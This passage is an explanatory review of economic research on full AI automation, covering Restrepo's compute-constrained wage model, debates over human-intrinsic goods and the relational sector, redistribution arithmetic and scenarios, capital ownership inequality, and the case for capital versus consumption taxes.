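The path to full automation depends on whether compute or algorithms are the main constraint. If compute is scarce, firms may know how to automate a task long before doing so is worth the compute. They start with the tasks that need the least compute, and workers gradually move to others. Each time this happens, pay for a given skill falls for a while, but total wages keep rising. Firms automate a worker's last task only once pay has risen to the cost of the compute needed to do it, so wages don't drop suddenly.

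If algorithms rather than compute are the constraint, firms automate each task as soon as someone discovers how. Until then, the only people who can do a bottleneck task may earn a large premium. The discovery eliminates that premium immediately, as in the fall from 4,444 to 1. Restrepo warns that inequality could rise sharply during the transition because different workers lose their premiums at different times.

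The real transition will probably combine the two, as Thompson and colleagues expect, because tasks differ widely in how much compute they need. Restrepo suggests in his slides that demand for compute from high-value uses such as science could keep AI out of much of the economy for a time. That would make the transition smoother.

### Objections to the model

Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for the "human touch" of a therapist or nurse, which some people doubt it can replace. He imagines an AI system that matches the best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and is always available, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a human. This addresses doubts about the quality of care, but not the objection that some customers want a person regardless of quality. Thompson and colleagues cite sports, where human struggle is part of what people pay to see. In his slides,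 Restrepo answers that sports and arts compete with AI-generated entertainment, and that even an infinitely valued art form would support growing wages for only a select few.

Thompson and colleagues also question constant returns. Restrepo's production function covers what people want as well as how firms produce it, and richer people spend a larger share of their money on health care, education and entertainment. This criticism does not affect the ceiling on pay, which requires only that firms switch to compute when it is cheaper. The no-AGI zone is more vulnerable, because the proof assumes that a small group can produce, in proportion to its size, everything the old economy did.

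They also criticize Restrepo for assuming growth in compute instead of explaining it. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but by only 4% a year in 2015–2018. If chips stop improving, more compute will require proportionally more spending, and automation could stall because people remain cheaper. They cite a study of computer vision which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. These are good reasons to doubt any precise date for automation.

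Their evidence that AI itself might need vastly more compute is out of date. In 2025 they noted that the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, was 16%, compared with an average of 62% for humans. By that December, ARC Prize, which runs the test, had verified a commercial model at 37.6%. A year later, four teams scored above 85%, and the best reached 91.25% (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

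Labor can keep a positive share if some essential task stays beyond automation. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, argues that physical work might include such a task, because movement and perception are easy for people but require enormous amounts of computation from machines. He combines physical and cognitive work with an elasticity of substitution of 1, so labor's share settles at the weight of physical work in production. This result holds only if a physical task needs infinite compute or total compute stops growing. Bara therefore disputes Restrepo's premises but not his reasoning. In Bara's numerical example, where the compute needed is very large but finite, labor's share falls to one half when machines take over cognitive work and to zero when they take over physical work.

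## Would nearly all income go to the owners of capital?

Even if machines can do every task, people might still want some goods partly because a human provides them. If consumers spent enough on these goods, labor would keep a large share of income. In Trammell and Korinek's exception to the zero-share result, machines build machines but consumption still needs people. This exception holds only if an elasticity has one exact value. Trammell has since examined what happens if people have as much as they want of what machines can make.

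### Goods that people want from people

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell calls goods such as concerts and sports "human-intrinsic", because hiring human performers is part of what it means to put them on. He shows how these goods could keep labor's share high, using a consumer whose utility, or satisfaction, is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human labor the consumer buys. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of utility and human labor at most 1, so this consumer has no strong taste for human work. But the utility from one more machine-made good is 10e^(−K), which shrinks exponentially as K grows.

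Prices must be proportional to this extra utility, or consumers could gain by buying less of one good and more of the other. Spending on machine-made goods is therefore proportional to K × 10e^(−K), and spending on labor to L × e^(−L). If L stays at 1, labor receives 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. As K rises from 1 to 10, the price of a machine-made good falls from ten times the price of labor to about a thousandth of it.

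Most growth models treat output as a single good that people can either consume or turn into capital, one for one, so machines can't become cheaper relative to consumer goods. In these models, labor can keep its share only if making machines also requires people. Trammell thinks it's more realistic to let the relative price of machines fall, as it has in recent decades.

### Why the share could still approach zero

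Trammell nevertheless expects labor's share to approach zero, partly because things besides human labor will stay scarce. Natural resources, unspoiled beaches, historical artifacts and patented products could also absorb spending. Mining alone makes up 1.2% of American GDP, about twice as much as all wages in arts, entertainment and recreation.

People also compete in lawsuits, advertising and war, where success depends on how much they use relative to their rivals. If everyone doubles their use of legal services, an extra unit does about half as much for its buyer, so its price halves and total spending stays the same. This would stop labor's share from rising to 100%, but it wouldn't push the share to zero. Military spending could push it to zero if the side with more machines almost always won, because an extra machine would then stay valuable however many there were.

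Some wants may have no limit, such as living longer or, for some philanthropists, creating more happy beings. People with such wants would tend to save the most and end up with most of the wealth. In principle, one such person could drive the capital share to 100%.

People's time is also limited, so if machine-made entertainment became good enough, they might choose it over a human performance even if the performance were free.

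The most important reason may be that people keep inventing new goods. In Forethought's essay, imaginary economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predict that people will eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and will spend nearly all their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today because other companies kept creating new drinks. Trammell also cites a 2023 study of the United States by Joachim Hubmer, which found that richer people spend more of their budgets on labor-intensive goods and that machines have become cheaper. Both should raise labor's share, but it still fell because new technology kept creating more uses for capital.

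These examples are good evidence that people don't run out of things to buy, but weaker evidence about demand for human contact, because people also did much of the work of making the new goods. Nobody has yet seen how much consumers will pay for a human nurse or teacher when an equally capable machine is available.

Even if labor's share stayed above zero, it could settle below 5%. Or it could stay higher only because a few star entertainers earned so much, while everyone else's wages fell toward zero as a share of GDP. Trammell points out that in either case, inheritance would matter almost as much as if labor's share were zero.

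### Imas on the relational sector

Alex Imas gives more weight to human contact. He is a professor at the University of Chicago and directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, which develops the technology. In June 2026 he debated the question with Trammell, now head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, in Dwarkesh Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*.

Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that people value more when a human is involved. He thinks the sector could include many ordinary jobs, so performers are the wrong example. A doctor now spends much of the day on insurance forms and phone calls. Machines could take over all of this work, and patients might still pay extra for a human to deliver the diagnosis and offer support.

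In an experiment, Imas and his colleagues asked people to bid real money for an art print. Participants bid much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if AI had. When they heard that there were 500 copies, they bid much less for the human-made print but about the same for the AI-made one. Imas concludes that they partly wanted a connection with the artist. If so, the premium for human work could shrink when one person serves many customers.

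Imas agrees that labor's share would go to zero if new machine-made goods appeared fast enough and human services didn't expand in the same way, and he doesn't predict that it will stay high. His main complaint is that economists lack the data to tell whether this will happen, and he wants surveys that measure what people would pay to keep a human in each part of a service. Trammell still expects spending on human-intrinsic goods to be negligible, but he told Patel that "it could go either way".

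### A smaller share of a larger economy

If the economy grows enough, workers can earn as much in total even as their share of income falls. The economist Alex Tabarrok calculates how much growth this takes in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*. He assumes that without AI, GDP per person would grow by 2% a year and workers would receive 60% of it. If AI raises growth to 5%, GDP after ten years is 34% larger than it would have been. Labor's share could then fall to 45% without reducing total labor income. With 10% growth, it could fall to 28%.

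If labor's share fell further, transfers could make up the difference. In Tabarrok's most optimistic scenario for technology, growth is 10% and labor's share is 22.9%, so the necessary transfer is only 5.3% of GDP.

The same calculation applies if labor's share is zero and transfers have to replace all labor income. The table shows the transfers needed, as a percentage of GDP, to match what workers would have earned without AI.

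| Annual growth with AI | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 60% |
| 5% | 45% | 34% |
| 10% | 28% | 13% |

With 10% growth, the burden is large at first but shrinks quickly. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) puts total American tax revenue at about 25% of GDP. Even with very fast growth, transfers after ten years would take a larger share of GDP than all taxes do now, and the government would have to fund them without taxing wages. Matching the path without AI is also a modest goal, since owners of capital would still keep 87% of GDP after 20 years of 10% growth.

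### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies a task model to the years up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, an arm of the AI developer Anthropic, published the paper. Korinek and Charles Jones wrote it for the institute and Restrepo advises Anthropic, so each of the three main works on full automation has an author with a tie to the company.

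In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and labor's share is 45% instead of 60%. Total labor income is therefore about the same as it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81% higher.

Within that total, income shifts substantially between workers. In cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs, wages are 11.5% lower than without AI and employment is 21.5% below its mid-2026 level. In all other occupations, wages are 34% higher. Compensating the cognitive workers would cost about 9% of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. Korinek and colleagues say transfers this large have never been made in response to technological change.

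*AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok 2026) finds this too pessimistic. Over ten years, many accountants would retire, and young people would train as nurses instead. Governments could also replace taxes on labor with taxes on consumption. If labor's share were 45%, each dollar of tax shifted this way would save workers about 55 cents. But this helps less as full automation approaches, because there is less wage income left to exempt from tax.

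Labor income could also fall. In the extreme scenario, average wages end up 10% higher than without AI, but 9% lower if the supply of capital responds slowly to higher returns. Compensating workers for their losses is hardest when AI replaces many of them without raising productivity much. In one such case, GDP is only 7% higher, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84% of the gain.

Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their scenarios. They also leave out advances in robotics, so even their extreme scenario involves only partial automation. In that scenario, wages outside cognitive work rise because machines can't yet do that work, a protection that full automation would remove.

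### Who owns the capital

Whether a labor share of zero would make people poor depends on who owns the capital. Everyone would have the same income if they all owned equal parts of the capital stock, but if a few families owned all of it, everyone else would depend on transfers or charity.

Ownership in the United States is very unequal. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The US coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets and all income came from capital, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

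They expect the actual outcome to be even more unequal, because people own different kinds of capital. The wealthiest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded stocks, and the poorest half own 1%. About half of that poorer group's wealth is in housing, which contributes little to making computers or robots.

Trammell and Patel also argue that inequality would keep growing. Rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns, as Thomas Piketty emphasized in his 2013 book on capital. In the past, their saving partly offset its own effect on inequality, because more capital lowered returns and raised wages. Once machines can replace labor, that no longer happens. If one family's wealth grows by 10% a year and another's by 8%, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's doubles about every 38 years.

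Poor countries would face a similar problem. They have been catching up by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive. If labor no longer matters much, a country's relative income will depend mainly on how much capital it starts with.

Unequal returns are one of the less certain parts of the argument. Trammell and Patel point out that private companies, which small investors can rarely buy into, rose from 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19% today. But by June 2026 Trammell was more optimistic, telling Patel that investing in the whole economy is already fairly easy and that he expects it to become easier.

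### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel recommend a highly progressive tax on capital. They accept that this would discourage saving and slow growth more than it would today, because growth under full automation would depend on accumulating capital.

The tax would have to be global, because robot factories could go almost anywhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after around a decade if capital earns 5% a year, but after only one year if it earns 100%.

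Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both the forecast and the remedy. He argues that labor's share can reach zero only if capital keeps growing forever, which means its return must always cover depreciation plus the return savers require. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers require 3%, machines must return more than 33% a year, no matter how many there already are. Otherwise capital stops growing, and its share of income might settle at 70% or 80%.

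This is a fair challenge to models that assume unlimited growth in capital or compute. But obsolescence limits that growth less than it seems to, because a chip loses value mostly when newer chips do more for the same money, which also makes it cheaper to add computing capacity.

Albrecht argues that workers would end up paying for a tax on capital. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will invest less until the return before tax has risen enough to cover the tax. Workers then have less capital to work with, so their wages fall. A global tax would stop capital from moving abroad, but people could still save less.

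His argument is strongest during the transition, while extra capital still raises wages. Once machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages no longer depend on the amount of capital. A capital tax could then leave wages unchanged, though it would still reduce the output available for transfers.

### Taxing consumption instead

Other economists object that governments have options besides a capital tax. According to Albrecht, Basil Halperin pointed out that governments could still tax consumption or a fixed factor such as land. But natural resources account for so little of today's income that taxing them couldn't pay for much until their share rose.

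A consumption tax could raise far more. At a rate of 25%, the government takes a fifth of whatever people spend, whether the money came from wages or from wealth. If the rate stays constant, people gain nothing by spending sooner, so the tax doesn't discourage saving. After the economist Tom Holden raised the issue, Trammell and Patel acknowledged that a consumption tax could equalize what people have after tax. They added that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would cause no inefficiency in a simple economy that runs on capital alone.

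Korinek and Lockwood prefer a consumption tax for the period when labor is losing its importance but people still consume most of what the economy produces. They show that the most a government can raise by taxing labor, as a fraction of output, is

s / (1 + εs)

where s is the labor share and ε measures how strongly people's work responds to after-tax pay. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when labor's share is 60%, but under 10% when it is 10%. If evasion limits how high the consumption tax can go, they would add a tax on capital income.

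They also consider a later stage in which autonomous AI systems use a growing share of resources for their own purposes, so taxes on human consumption miss most of the economy. At that stage, they propose taxing the AI systems' capital directly. In their simple model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly around 4% a year.

The disagreement with Trammell and Patel is partly about goals. A flat consumption tax can give everyone a good income while ownership of capital becomes ever more concentrated. Trammell and Patel also want to prevent that concentration, because they think ownership brings power.

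### Sharing income or sharing ownership

Restrepo briefly suggests two ways to share the gains. One is a universal income, paid for by redistributing what the owners of compute earn. The other is to treat compute as a public resource, like land, and distribute its returns broadly.

Imas worries that people who rely on a government check would depend too much on who is in power. He sees an advantage in universal basic capital, which would give everyone shares of their own. But the shares would take time to produce returns, and someone would have to choose the investments. If the leading AI company failed and a robotics company took over its business, people with the wrong shares could be left with little. In the same conversation with Patel, Trammell suggested that governments could use a broad tax to buy shares and hand them out, which would spread ownership without seizing particular companies.

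Any of these policies needs a government willing to maintain it. Thompson and colleagues warn that wealth inequality could give the shareholders of AI companies overwhelming political power. Those shareholders might then change the rules so that workers no longer earn their marginal product. Restrepo's result that total wages can't fall below their pre-AGI level would then no longer apply, because it assumes competitive pay.

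Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier while democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep large rewards to encourage hard work. But they acknowledge that an elite with a robotic military might not need popular support. Some scholars argue that democracy spread because industrial economies needed large numbers of workers, who could organize. Trammell and Patel reply that people can also have power because they can cause destruction, even if they aren't needed for production.
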